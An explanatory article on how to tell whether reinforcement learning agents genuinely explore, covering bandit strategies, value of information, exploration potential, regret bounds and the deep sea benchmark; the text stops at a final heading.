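# How to measure exploration in reinforcement learning agents

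## What exploration is in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Without being shown the correct action, the program tries one, receives a numerical reward based on the result, and adjusts its behaviour. Because the reward reflects only the action taken, the program must sometimes try other actions to learn about them. *Exploration* is acting to gain information that can improve later choices, while *exploitation* is choosing what looks best on the information already held.

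*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, treats the trade-off between exploration and exploitation as a central concept. Much of the research on it concerns how to build programs that balance the two well. Finding out whether an existing program explores at all, and how well, is a different problem.

### A maze and two slot machines

In a simple example, the *agent* is a program that moves through a small maze. Its *state* is the square it stands on, and its *actions* are steps to a neighbouring square. From the entrance, a short corridor runs left to a prize of 1 point. A longer corridor runs right and turns a corner, and the agent has never reached its end. The points are the *reward*. An *episode* is one run from the entrance to the end of either corridor, after which the agent starts again at the entrance of the same maze. The agent's *history* is everything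 it has observed, done and earned in this maze so far.

An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as a function that takes the current state and returns a probability for each action. This definition is enough for an agent that already knows its maze. An agent that is still learning the maze also needs its history, because the entrance square looks the same whether or not the agent has been down the right-hand corridor.

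Exploration and exploitation conflict because the agent can take only one corridor per episode. Suppose the left-hand corridor always ends in 1 point, while the right-hand corridor ends in 5 points in one maze out of ten and in nothing in the other nine. Going right is then worth half a point on average, so with a single episode left, the agent should go left. With ten episodes left in the same maze, it should try the right-hand corridor first and then keep to whichever side paid more. This earns 13.1 points on average, compared with 10 for going left every time. The best choice depends on the *horizon*, the number of remaining choices in which the agent can still use the information.

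Researchers often study exploration in a simpler setting than a maze, called a *bandit* task after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. The agent repeatedly chooses among several options whose average rewards it does not know, and it sees only the reward of the option it picks. With two slot machines, for example, each play shows whether the chosen machine won but gives no information about the other machine's odds. Playing does not move the agent or change the machines, so only what the agent has learned carries over from one play to the next. This makes bandit tasks convenient for studying exploration.

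### Four reference agents

Suppose an agent has won six of ten plays on machine A and one of two plays on machine B. Four standard agents would choose the next machine differently, and researchers often compare the behaviour of less transparent agents with theirs.

The *greedy* agent estimates each machine's win rate from its history and plays the machine with the highest estimate. It never tries a machine just to learn about it, so it can keep playing a worse one. In *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) simulated a greedy agent ten thousand times on three machines with win rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and it did not always end up on the best one. If the agent happens to win its first two plays on the worst machine, its estimate for that machine rises above the 0.5 it assumes for machines it has not tried. Further plays pull the estimate towards 0.7, which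 is still above 0.5, so the agent never has a reason to switch.

The *epsilon-greedy* agent makes the greedy choice most of the time, but with a small probability ε (epsilon) it picks at random instead. In the version that Russo and colleagues describe, the random pick can land on the greedy option, so with two machines and ε = 0.1 the agent plays the less promising machine 5% of the time. In *Learning to Play*, the random pick always falls on some other option, so the figure is 10%. In both versions, the agent decides whether to deviate without regard to how much it has learned about each machine. Russo and colleagues call this "dithering". *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, uses the same word for a related fault in tasks with many steps, where an epsilon-greedy agent keeps changing direction.

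The *upper confidence bound* agent, or UCB, adds a bonus for ignorance. It first plays every machine once. After that, at play number t, it gives each machine a score and plays the highest. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, give the usual formula:

score = observed win rate + √(2 ln t / n)

Here n is the number of times the agent has played that machine and ln is the natural logarithm. The bonus shrinks each time the agent plays the machine. It grows slowly with t while the agent plays other machines, so the agent eventually plays this one again. The procedure uses randomness only to break ties.

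Thompson proposed *Thompson sampling* in 1933 for dividing patients between two treatments in clinical trials. The agent represents its belief about each machine's win rate as a probability distribution and acts on a random draw from it. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the version for machines where each play either wins or loses. The agent counts each machine's wins S and losses F. Before every play, it draws one number per machine from the distribution Beta(S + 1, F + 1), a curve over the possible win rates from 0 to 1 that starts flat and narrows as results come in. It plays the machine with the largest draw and updates that machine's counts. A machine with few plays has a wide curve, so its draw is sometimes the largest even when its average is lower. Russo and colleagues point out that the agent chooses each machine with exactly the probability that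 it is the best one, given the history.

Applied to the history above, with the thirteenth play still to come, the four procedures give:

| Agent | Machine A (6 wins in 10) | Machine B (1 win in 2) | Next play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.60 | 0.50 | A |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1, random pick over both machines | 0.60 | 0.50 | A with probability 0.95, B with 0.05 |
| UCB | 0.60 + 0.72 = 1.32 | 0.50 + 1.60 = 2.10 | B |
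| Thompson sampling | draw from Beta(7, 5) | draw from Beta(2, 2) | A with probability 0.62, B with 0.38 |

Machine B's score of 2.10 is higher than any possible win rate because it includes a bonus, which is still very large after only two plays. The UCB agent uses the score only to rank the machines.

Epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling both choose at random, and over a short run they can look alike. Russo and colleagues give an example in which they behave differently. One option has won 600 times in 1,000 plays, another 400 times in 1,000, and a third twice in 5. Thompson sampling picks them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The option with 400 wins is almost certainly not the best, so there is no point in testing it again, while the option with five plays might be. An epsilon-greedy agent splits its experiments equally between those two options and so wastes half of them.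 It would waste a larger share if there were more options that were almost certainly not the best.

### Three places where exploration can happen

In the bandit examples, the agent learns and acts at the same time, following a hand-written rule. Most modern agents are neural networks, and their behaviour comes from a long training phase in which an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. Exploration can therefore happen in more than one place.

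Exploration can occur during training. Developers add noise to the agent's actions, as in epsilon-greedy, or give it a bonus on top of the real reward for visiting states it has seldom visited. Wang and colleagues describe a common bonus proportional to 1/√N(s), where N(s) counts the visits to state s over many training episodes. Developers can remove both the noise and the bonus once training ends. An agent that went down the right-hand corridor a thousand times in training because of such a bonus may afterwards walk straight to the prize, and it may take the same route in a new maze where the prize is somewhere else.

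The boundary is not always clear. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) fine-tuned language models on ten-option bandits and tested several of these devices. A bonus of +1 for each option the model had not yet tried in the current episode brought it closer to the UCB agent. The paper also tested epsilon-greedy noise with ε = 0.1 and left it on during evaluation, so some of the variety in that model's choices came from a random number generator outside the model. A count of how often the model tried new options would include those random picks.

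A trained agent can also explore within a single task while its weights stay fixed, using only the history in its input or memory. This is called *in-context exploration*. Agents usually acquire this ability by training on many related tasks, through which they learn how to learn. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), for example, describes a method in which a language model attempts a task over several episodes and uses feedback and its own written reflections from earlier episodes to choose its strategy for the next.

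Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, showed how much exploration at test time can differ from exploration during training. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights to predict the value of each action in a bandit with three options, with no bonus for novelty. The training data came from uniformly random play, so the model did no exploring while it learned. At test time it chose the option with the highest predicted value. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an agent that knows the best option scores 1, the model scored 0.70 when the same three options stayed in place for 30 episodes on average. Thompson sampling scored 0.61 and epsilon-greedy 0.50. The model's score fell to 0.04 when the options typically changed after every episode, and to −0.05 when the researchers cut its memory to 32 tokens (the word fragments a language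 model reads and writes). The training data came from random play in all these conditions, so they would have scored much the same on a measure of how varied the training actions were. However, Rentschler and Roberts rely mainly on reward as evidence of exploration in the bandit, and an agent that only made better use of the same information would also earn more reward.

The remaining place is specific to language models that learn from their own attempts. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the terms from the maze to these models as follows. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token, and an episode is one complete answer. The reward typically arrives only at the end, for instance 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. The next state is always the old text plus the new token, so the only randomness is in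 how the model samples its tokens.

In one widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the training program samples a group of answers to the same problem, scores them, and makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Exploration here means sampling answers that differ enough for one of them to be better than the rest. It is a property of the whole group, so it can be present even if each answer contains only one approach. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of the standard algorithms narrow the range of answers a model samples as training goes on.

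A measure made for one of these places may be uninformative in another. Visit counts, for example, show which squares of a maze an agent has neglected over thousands of training episodes. Wang and colleagues wanted to apply the same idea inside a single answer of a language model, but there each state contains all the text before it. No state ever occurs twice, so the number of distinct states is just the length of the answer. They counted distinct short runs of tokens instead. That count still had a correlation above 0.96 with length in their training runs, so it is hard to say how much information it adds.

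The randomness of a model's next token raises a similar difficulty. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) distinguishes the randomness measured on fresh training samples from that of the finished model on later tasks. Among the finished models it compares, the one with the most random choices was not the most likely to solve a task at least once in sixteen tries.

One kind of exploration can still lead to another. *e3* (2025) analyses a deliberately simple model of text generation in which more exploration during training leads to more in-context exploration, meaning longer answers that chain more attempts together. That link depends on the set-up, so an evaluator would have to check it for each new agent.

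An agent's behaviour alone often doesn't show how it chose an action. Suppose an agent with the two-machine history above plays machine B on the thirteenth play. A UCB agent would have done so with certainty, a Thompson sampling agent with probability 0.38, and an epsilon-greedy agent with probability 0.05. A script that plays A ten times and then B three times, whatever the results, would also have played B. The play therefore rules out only the greedy agent. A stated reason wouldn't identify the process either, because a language model could write that it wanted to learn more about B, and the script could print the same sentence.

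Knowing how an agent was trained isn't enough to tell information seeking from behaviour that resembles it either. Rentschler and Roberts also trained a version of their bandit agent to maximise only the current episode's reward, so nothing in its objective rewarded gathering information for later use. It still varied its choices at first, settled down as results came in, and scored about as well as the original.

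## What makes a choice exploratory

A choice is exploratory if the agent makes it because the outcome could improve later choices, and would choose differently if it could not use the outcome. This definition depends on the agent's aim rather than on how the behaviour looks, and an evaluator can't determine that aim from a list of actions. The definition is based on the *value of information*, which is how much the outcome of an action would be worth for later choices. In a small task, an evaluator can compute this value.

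### Two machines and one more pull

Suppose slot machine A pays 1 with probability 0.55, and the agent knows this. It has never played machine B and considers every win rate from 0 to 1 equally likely (a *uniform prior*), so its average estimate for B is 0.50. With one pull left, A is the better choice.

With two pulls left, playing A twice earns 1.10 on average. If the agent starts with B, it expects 0.50 from the first pull, and the result then guides the second. A win has probability 0.5 and raises its estimate for B to 2/3, so it stays with B. A loss lowers the estimate to 1/3, so it moves to A. The expected total is slightly more than 1.10:

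0.5 + 0.5 × (2/3) + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.108

Starting with B lowers the expected reward on the first pull by 0.05 but raises it on the second from 0.55 to 0.608, so the value of information is 0.058. If the agent had to fix both pulls in advance, it could not use the first result, and starting with B would earn at most 1.05. B is therefore worth trying first only because of the information it provides. With one pull left, that information has no value, and choosing B is a mistake.

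With three pulls left, the advantage of starting with B grows to 0.075 (1.725 against 1.65). A longer horizon also raises the win rate machine A would need before B stopped being worth a try. This break-even rate is 0.500 with one pull left, 0.556 with two and 0.591 with three. *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (2016) calls it the finite-horizon Gittins index of a machine, which depends on the agent's current belief about the machine and on the remaining time.

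For normally distributed rewards, *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) writes the Gittins index as the agent's estimate plus a bonus of √(2σ² ln β), where σ² is the variance of the agent's belief and β grows with the number of rounds left. The standard UCB formula uses the number of plays so far but not the number remaining, so a UCB agent would add the same bonus even if the current play were its last.

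### Beliefs as part of the state

The two-pull calculation works because the agent plans over its own future beliefs. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) describes the general version, called a *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*. A state in this process combines the agent's physical state with its whole history, and the rewards are the ones the agent expects given that history. With the two machines, nothing physical changes, but pulling B moves the state from "B untried" to either "B won once" or "B lost once", each with probability 0.5. The agent knows these probabilities even though it doesn't know B's win rate, so it can plan as it would in a task whose rules it knew. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states that learning optimally in the unknown task is equivalent to solving this larger, known one.

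Lidayan and colleagues use the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where eating gives a certain reward of 21. Crawling to a neighbouring bush reduces its reward by 5, and there is a one in ten chance that the bush is the better food source. A caterpillar that puts enough weight on future meals should go and look, since it can come back if the bush is empty, but one that discounts the future steeply is right to stay and eat.

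They then split the value of a state into two parts. The *value of opportunity* is what the physical state would be worth to an optimal agent that had learned nothing yet, and the *value of information* is what the history adds to that. With one pull left on the two machines, the value of opportunity is 0.55. A win on B raises the total to 0.667, so its value of information is 0.117, while a loss adds nothing. The average of 0.117 and 0 is the 0.058 found above.

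Under this definition, information has value only if it helps the agent earn more reward. Watching television may teach an agent a lot and still have zero value. Searching an empty part of a maze has positive value because the agent can then concentrate on the rest. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly says that optimal exploration does not aim to reduce uncertainty about irrelevant parts of the environment.

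### Dual control

Control engineers had reached much the same idea by 1960. Alexander Feldbaum saw that a controller of an uncertain process must both steer the process towards the goal and disturb it to learn how it responds. He called this *dual control* (Corva, 2026, *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*).

Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, work through a system whose only unknown is how strongly the state responds to the controller's input. The simplest controller treats its current estimate as exact. It learns from whatever happens but never chooses an input for what it might reveal. A "cautious" controller looks one step ahead and allows for its uncertainty, so the less it knows, the weaker its inputs. When it is very uncertain, it hardly acts, so it learns almost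 nothing and stays uncertain, which engineers call the turn-off phenomenon. A controller probes, or acts in order to learn, only when it plans at least two steps ahead. In their example, the best first input for such a controller is some distance from zero, because a larger input reveals more about the response.

A test for exploration should check how uncertainty changes an agent's behaviour, not just whether it does. The cautious controller's behaviour depends on its uncertainty, but uncertainty makes it avoid the informative action.

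Probing is also pointless unless some actions reveal more than others. Corva gives an example in which an agent reads its position from a noisy sensor and can either stay at 0 or move to 2. If the noise is the same everywhere, both actions yield the same information. If the noise variance at position x is 1 + x², staying yields about 0.55 nats and moving about 0.17 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A test built on the constant-noise version could not detect exploration, because neither action is more informative than the other.

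### Whether an ideal agent explores

Fellows, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Exploration Networks*, argue that an agent that plans over its beliefs faces no dilemma between exploration and exploitation. The argument has four premises:

1. The agent starts with a prior over the environments it might be in and updates it by Bayes' rule.
2. By averaging over this belief, it can work out how likely each next observation and reward is after any action, and how its belief would then change.
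3. Finding the policy with the highest expected total reward is therefore a planning problem, and its solution depends only on the history.
4. The dilemma arises only if the best policy depends on facts about the environment that the agent has not observed.

The agent therefore has nothing to trade off. It just takes the action with the highest expected total reward. If we add a fifth premise, that exploring means accepting less expected reward in order to learn, then an ideal agent never explores. Fellows and colleagues don't draw this stronger conclusion, and they call the policies of such agents a "gold standard for exploration".

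The fifth premise does not distinguish the reward of the next step from the total reward. With two pulls left, the ideal agent accepts 0.05 less on the first pull because the result is useful for the second. This choice maximises total reward, and one can still compute how much of its value comes from information by comparing it with the same choice made by an agent that cannot use the result. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, also describes the optimal policy as selecting actions both for the reward they yield and for information that can earn more reward later.

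An evaluator may not be able to tell from a single choice whether the agent was exploring. If the agent's estimate for B were 0.60 instead of 0.50, B would be the better pull with or without the information it provides. The evaluator can tell that information made the difference only when immediate reward and information favour different options.

The argument also depends heavily on the first premise, because an ideal agent with a bad prior can explore terribly. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) constructs "dogmatic" priors under which a Bayesian agent may never take an exploratory action. In a bandit task, such an agent can stay forever on any option with a nonzero expected reward.

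Even with a reasonable prior, an ideal agent can stop exploring too early to find the best action. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The risky action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns probability one half to it never giving a reward. Future rewards lose a tenth of their weight with each step. At the start, trying the risky action once has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always taking the safe action, so the agent must explore. Suppose it tries the risky action again at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that this action will never give a reward is now at least 102/103, and the value of another try is less than 0.46. The agent therefore stops trying it for good, even though the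 rewards might start at step 101.

*The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) points out that learning under the Gittins index rule can remain incomplete with discounting but is complete without it.

### Exploration potential

An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment it considers possible, it eventually does as well as possible from its current situation. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) notes that ideal Bayesian agents generally aren't asymptotically optimal, and proves that a form of Thompson sampling is, on average over its possible histories. *Exploration Potential* (Leike, 2016) asks how much exploration this kind of optimality requires and proposes a quantity to measure the exploration still missing.

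To compute it, take each environment the agent considers possible and find the policy that would be best there. Compare what that policy would really earn in that environment with what the agent's current model predicts for it. *Exploration potential* is the average size of this gap, weighted by how probable the agent considers each environment:

EP(h) = Σ w(ν | h) · | V(ν) − V̂(ν) |

Here h is the history, w(ν | h) is the probability the agent gives to environment ν, V(ν) is the true value of the best policy for ν, and V̂(ν) is the model's prediction of that value. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the result is too, and a lower result means less remains to be explored.

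When machine A is known to pay 0.55 and machine B is untried, the exploration potential is 0.124. Only the environments where B beats A contribute, since the agent already predicts A's payout correctly. Pulling A again doesn't change the exploration potential, but pulling B lowers it to 0.107 after a win or 0.074 after a loss, an average of 0.091. If A pays 0.95 instead, the agent knows just as little about B, but the exploration potential is only 0.024 because B is unlikely to be the better machine.

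Exploration potential therefore gives little weight to information that wouldn't change what the agent should do. Leike illustrates this with three options whose average rewards are 0.6, 0.5 and −1. Playing any of them once gives the same amount of information. An agent that maximised information about the environment would keep returning to the third, although a few plays are enough to show that it is bad. Exploration potential would lead the agent to concentrate on the other two.

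Leike's main result is that an agent becomes asymptotically optimal if and only if its exploration potential goes to zero, but each direction needs a condition. For the "if" direction, Leike proves a bound on how far an agent falls short when it follows the policy its model rates highest:

shortfall ≤ prediction error for the policy it follows + exploration potential / belief in the true environment

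The prediction error goes to zero because Leike assumes that the agent learns to predict the rewards of whatever it keeps doing. The other term goes to zero if exploration potential does, as long as the agent's belief in the true environment stays above zero. The agent must also end up acting on what it has learned, because an agent that plays all machines in rotation forever also drives its exploration potential down but keeps playing the bad ones.

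For the "only if" direction, suppose the agent becomes optimal in every environment it considers possible. It then follows nearly the best policy and learns to predict that policy's results, so the gap closes. This holds only if no very different policy comes equally close to the best value. Otherwise the agent could settle on that other policy and never learn what the best one would earn.

Exploration potential depends on the history, the prior and the agent's model, but not on the policy that produced the history. In Leike's simulations with four machines, Thompson sampling, epsilon-greedy and a simple rotation all kept lowering exploration potential, though epsilon-greedy did so less effectively. A strategy that always played the best machine lowered it only slightly. Exploration potential is therefore good evidence of how much useful learning has taken place, but it gives none about whether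 the agent was trying to learn. Computing it requires the agent's beliefs, which are rarely available for a neural network. Leike suggests estimating it from a few randomly generated environments.

### Hard cases

Several kinds of agent collect information without seeking it, and we can tell most of them apart by how they choose between the two machines. The table gives the probability that each agent plays B next. Machine A still pays 0.55. In the last column, 50 of 100 plays of B have won, so the Bayesian estimate for B is still 0.50 but much more certain.

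| Agent | B untried, one pull left | B untried, two pulls left | B won 50 of 100, two pulls left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal Bayesian | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Greedy, plus a bonus of 1 for a machine's first play | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Greedy, assuming 0.7 for B until it has tried it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed sweep that has reached B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.16 |

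Someone could learn a great deal from the coin-flipping agent's history, but nothing the agent has learned or could still learn affects its next flip. Its behaviour is *imitated exploration*, which looks like exploration but does not depend on what the agent has yet to learn. The random picks of an epsilon-greedy agent are also imitated exploration, even if a designer added them so that the agent would gather data, because that purpose is the designer's and not the agent's.

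A fixed sweep is also imitated exploration, even when it is a sensible plan. For example, an agent might play every machine ten times and then keep playing the best one. It uses the results to choose that machine, but it would finish the ten plays on a machine even if the first three had been enough to judge it.

The agent with the novelty bonus responds to how familiar a machine is, and it stops favouring B once the bonus has gone. It still plays B on the last pull, when it can no longer use what it learns, because the bonus is part of what it maximises. Lidayan and colleagues describe a similar problem in a richer environment, where an agent rewarded for observations that are hard to predict can get stuck in front of a "noisy TV" that changes channels at random. The TV stays unpredictable but never teaches the agent anything useful. They regard such bonuses as stand-ins for the value of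 information, which common learning algorithms do not take into account. A bonus can stand in for that value only as long as novel observations are also useful.

The agent that wrongly assumes a win rate of 0.7 for B is exploiting. It picks the option that looks best on its present beliefs, and it would do so even with one pull left. It learns something only as a side effect. Its row in the table is the same as the novelty agent's, though. The drop to 0 in the last column happens because its estimate fell from 0.7 to 0.5, but an evaluator could mistake it for a response to reduced uncertainty. To vary uncertainty alone, the evaluator has to hold the agent's own estimate fixed, and the observed win rate may be a poor guide to that estimate.

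These cases suggest two marks of genuine exploration. First, when estimated rewards are equal, the agent is more inclined to try an option the less it knows about it. Second, this inclination fades as the horizon shortens, because the agent has less opportunity to use what it learns. In the table, only the ideal Bayesian agent changes its choice when the horizon alone changes. Psychologists built the Horizon Task around the same contrast between short and long horizons. Showing both marks would still not prove how an agent makes its choices, since an agent following a copied rule could show them too.

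Thompson sampling has only the first mark. It plays B less often once it has a precise estimate of B's reward, so it does more than imitate exploration. But it is just as likely to play B on the last pull as it would be with a thousand left. Russo and colleagues describe a gambler with fewer plays than machines, who would do better to settle for the best of the first few machines than to keep trying new ones. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (2018) proposes a variant for such cases that looks for a good enough option.

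Thompson sampling also does not account for how much an option reveals. In another of Russo and colleagues' examples, one of k options gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. An extra option never gives more than 0.5, but its exact reward identifies the best option. Thompson sampling never plays the extra option because it cannot be the best. With k = 100, Thompson sampling would try about fifty zero-reward options on average before finding the best one, while an agent that considered information would need to play the extra option only once to identify it.

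This may explain why the agent that Rentschler and Roberts trained only on the current episode's reward kept varying its choices in the bandit. They suggest that the network's value estimates behave like random draws from its beliefs, an effect they call pseudo-Thompson sampling, though they have not established the mechanism. If they are right, the agent varied its choices because it was uncertain, not because the information could be useful later. The difference mattered more in a small grid maze, where finding the goal takes many steps. On the same 0-to-1 scale as in the bandit, the agent trained only on the current episode's reward scored 0.408 in the maze, and an agent trained to value later episodes as well scored 0.670.

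## Regret and tasks that cannot be solved without exploring

Researchers usually judge exploration by how much reward the agent earns. An agent that finds out which options are good should earn more in the long run, and an evaluator can add up its rewards without knowing anything about its beliefs. But reward also depends on how easy the task is, what the agent knew beforehand, and how well it learns from what it sees.

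### Regret

*Regret* is the reward an agent loses by not making the best choice every time. Vernade and colleagues define it over T rounds as

Regret(T) = Σ ( V(π*) − V(π_t) ), summed over t = 1 to T

Here V(π*) is the expected reward of the best policy, and V(π_t) is the expected reward of the policy the agent used in round t. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) notes that regret in a bandit depends only on how often the agent plays each inferior option. If machine A wins with probability 0.6 and machine B with probability 0.5, each play of B adds 0.1 to the regret. An agent that chooses by flipping a coin plays B about 500 times in 1,000 rounds, so its regret is about 50.

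No learner can expect zero regret, because regret compares it with someone who already knows the win rates. In the earlier two-pull task, A's win rate is 0.55 and B's could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who knew B's win rate would earn 1.303 on average. The ideal Bayesian agent earns 1.108, so its regret is 0.194, while an agent that always plays A has a regret of 0.203. Even the ideal agent has regret because it starts without knowing B's win rate. A regret figure therefore means little until the evaluator compares it with the regret of other agents on the same task.

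Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* that minimising regret is the same as maximising expected total reward. Regret is still useful because a reasonable learner's regret per round should fall to zero, and we can compare how fast it falls for different agents. It never falls to zero for an epsilon-greedy agent with a constant ε. If ε = 0.1 and the agent chooses equally between both machines when it picks at random, it plays B at least 5% of the time however much it has learned, and so keeps losing at least 0.005 per play on average. Vernade and colleagues note that such an agent can still satisfy the classical conditions for eventually learning the best policy, which require it to keep trying every action in every state. Those conditions don't limit how much reward it loses while learning.

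### How much trying is unavoidable

In 1985, Lai and Robbins proved a lower limit on how often a good learner must play each inferior option. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) gives it as

E[n_i(T)] ≥ ( 1/KL_i + o(1) ) · ln T

where n_i(T) is the number of times the agent plays inferior option i in T rounds, and o(1) is a term that vanishes as T grows. KL_i is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the rewards of option i and those of the best option. It measures how much evidence an average play of option i gives that its rewards differ from the best option's.

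If the two machines win 50% and 60% of the time, the divergence is 0.0204, so the agent must play the worse machine about 49 ln T times in T plays. That is roughly 340 times in a thousand plays and 680 times in a million. If the worse machine wins only 10% of the time, the agent needs to play it only 25 times in a million.

The proof in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) shows where the logarithm comes from. It uses a second bandit that is identical except that B is slightly better than A. The agent can tell the two bandits apart only by playing B. After n plays of B, the probability that the good B has produced results as poor as the bad B's is about e^(−KL·n). If the agent gives up on B at that point, it has this probability of losing reward on nearly all of its T plays in the second bandit. To limit that expected loss, n has to grow in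 proportion to ln T.

The argument applies only to strategies that do well on every bandit of the given kind. An agent that always plays A has zero regret when A is better, which is below the limit, but it incurs regret on every play when B is better. So an agent whose average regret on one task stays below the limit in the long run must do badly on some other task.

The limit applies only in the long run. Once an epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 has settled on the right machine, it still plays the wrong one about 50 times in every thousand. This looks better than the limit of 340 for a thousand plays, but over a million plays it adds up to 50,000, compared with a limit of 680. The limit is also not useful for short runs with nearly equal options. For win rates of 0.599 and 0.600, the formula gives over three million plays of the worse machine in a run of a thousand. *Learning the distribution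 with largest mean* describes another kind of guarantee for such cases, where regret grows at most in proportion to √(KT) for K options and T plays, whatever the win rates.

Learners can reach the Lai-Robbins limit. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (2026) gives an upper bound on the number of inferior plays whose leading term matches that of the limit, for a wide range of reward distributions. Some continued testing of options that look worse is therefore necessary, and it adds little regret if the agent does it at the right rate.

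### Counting clearly suboptimal steps

Regret adds up small and large losses alike. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, proposed counting mistakes instead. The *sample complexity of exploration* is the number of time steps t at which

V_t(s_t) < V*(s_t) − ε

Here s_t is the agent's current state, V*(s_t) is the highest expected return any policy could achieve from that state, and V_t(s_t) is the agent's own expected return from that state as it continues to learn and act. The evaluator chooses the tolerance ε, which is unrelated to the ε in epsilon-greedy.

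Kakade proved that a suitable algorithm keeps this count, with high probability, below a limit that depends on the size of the task but not on the length of the run. In *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, Strehl, Li and Littman (2009) proved that in the worst case the count grows at least in proportion to the number of states times the number of actions.

The choice of tolerance can completely change how many plays count as mistakes. The epsilon-greedy agent on the right machine falls short by 0.005 per play. With a tolerance of 0.01 per play, none of its later plays count as mistakes, although its regret keeps rising. With a tolerance of 0.001, every play counts as a mistake, however long the agent runs.

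The count also leaves out how bad each mistake was and when it happened, as Strehl and colleagues note. And it compares the agent only with the best that is still possible from its current state. Suppose a maze has a trapdoor into a room with no rewards and no exit. An agent that falls in makes no further mistakes by this measure, since no agent could do better from inside the room. Kakade states explicitly that the guarantee covers only the states the agent visits.

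### Deep exploration

In a bandit, the agent can test any option with a single play, but in a larger task, the informative action may be many steps away, and the steps leading to it may reduce reward and provide no information. Osband and colleagues use the term *deep exploration* for exploration that takes into account how an action affects what the agent can learn later.

One example is a grid called *deep sea*, with N rows and N columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and moves down one row per step, going left or right each time. An episode lasts N steps. A chest in the bottom right corner contains either a treasure with a reward of 1 or a bomb with a reward of −1, with equal probability, and the agent can reach it only by moving right at every step. Each move right along this path gives a reward of −0.01/N. The agent has two actions, and which one moves it right varies from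 cell to cell, so it has to learn that too.

An agent that presses buttons at random opens the chest with probability 2^−N per episode. For N = 20 this is about one in a million, and for N = 50 it is less than one in a quadrillion. The table applies the analysis by Osband and colleagues to a grid with N = 20.

| Method | Episodes needed to learn the best policy, N = 20 |
|---|---|
| Best possible for this task | 10.5 on average |
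| Optimistic: assumes a treasure until it has seen a bomb | at most 20 |
| Thompson sampling, one draw per episode | about 40 |
| Random deviations from the greedy choice | around a million or more |
| Greedy | may never learn |
| Seeks information, but only one step ahead | may never learn |

The greedy agent stays away because the chest is worth 0 on average and the trip carries a penalty. The agent in the last row values information, but once it knows which button means "right" in the first cell, pressing that button again reduces its reward and reveals nothing new immediately, so it stops going. A test in which all the information is one step away would not expose this weakness.

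A Thompson sampling agent succeeds because it draws one guess about what the chest holds and acts on that guess for a whole episode. About half the time it guesses treasure and heads right as far as it knows how. If it made a new guess at every step, it would go right with probability one half each time and reach the chest no more often than an agent acting at random. The two versions are equally random at any single step and differ only over the whole path.

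*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) made deep sea a standard test. The suite is a collection of small experiments, each designed to test one ability. The deep sea experiment runs an agent for 10,000 episodes on each of 21 grids, from N = 10 to N = 50 in steps of two. The score is the percentage of runs in which the agent's average regret falls below 0.9 in fewer than 2^N episodes. An agent that never finds the reward has an average regret of about 0.99, so to pass, an agent must collect the reward in roughly one episode out of eleven.

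Testing on grids of increasing size shows how learning time grows with N, which is more informative than a pass or fail on one grid. Osband and colleagues tested three neural-network agents. DQN, which learns action values and explores with epsilon-greedy, and A2C, which learns a randomised policy directly, both did poorly. Only Bootstrapped DQN, which keeps several value estimates and follows one of them for a whole episode, kept learning on large grids.

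*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) applied the same test to soft Q-learning, an algorithm that rewards the agent for keeping its choices random. Soft Q-learning failed on large grids, where a neural-network version of Thompson sampling succeeded.

The version in the Behaviour Suite leaves out the bomb, so the bottom right corner always holds a reward. This weakens the test for agents trained on many such grids, because they could learn to head for that corner and would only need to work out what the buttons do on a new grid. With the bomb in half of the grids, they would still have to look into the chest and adjust their behaviour to what they found.

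### Montezuma's Revenge and the other Atari games

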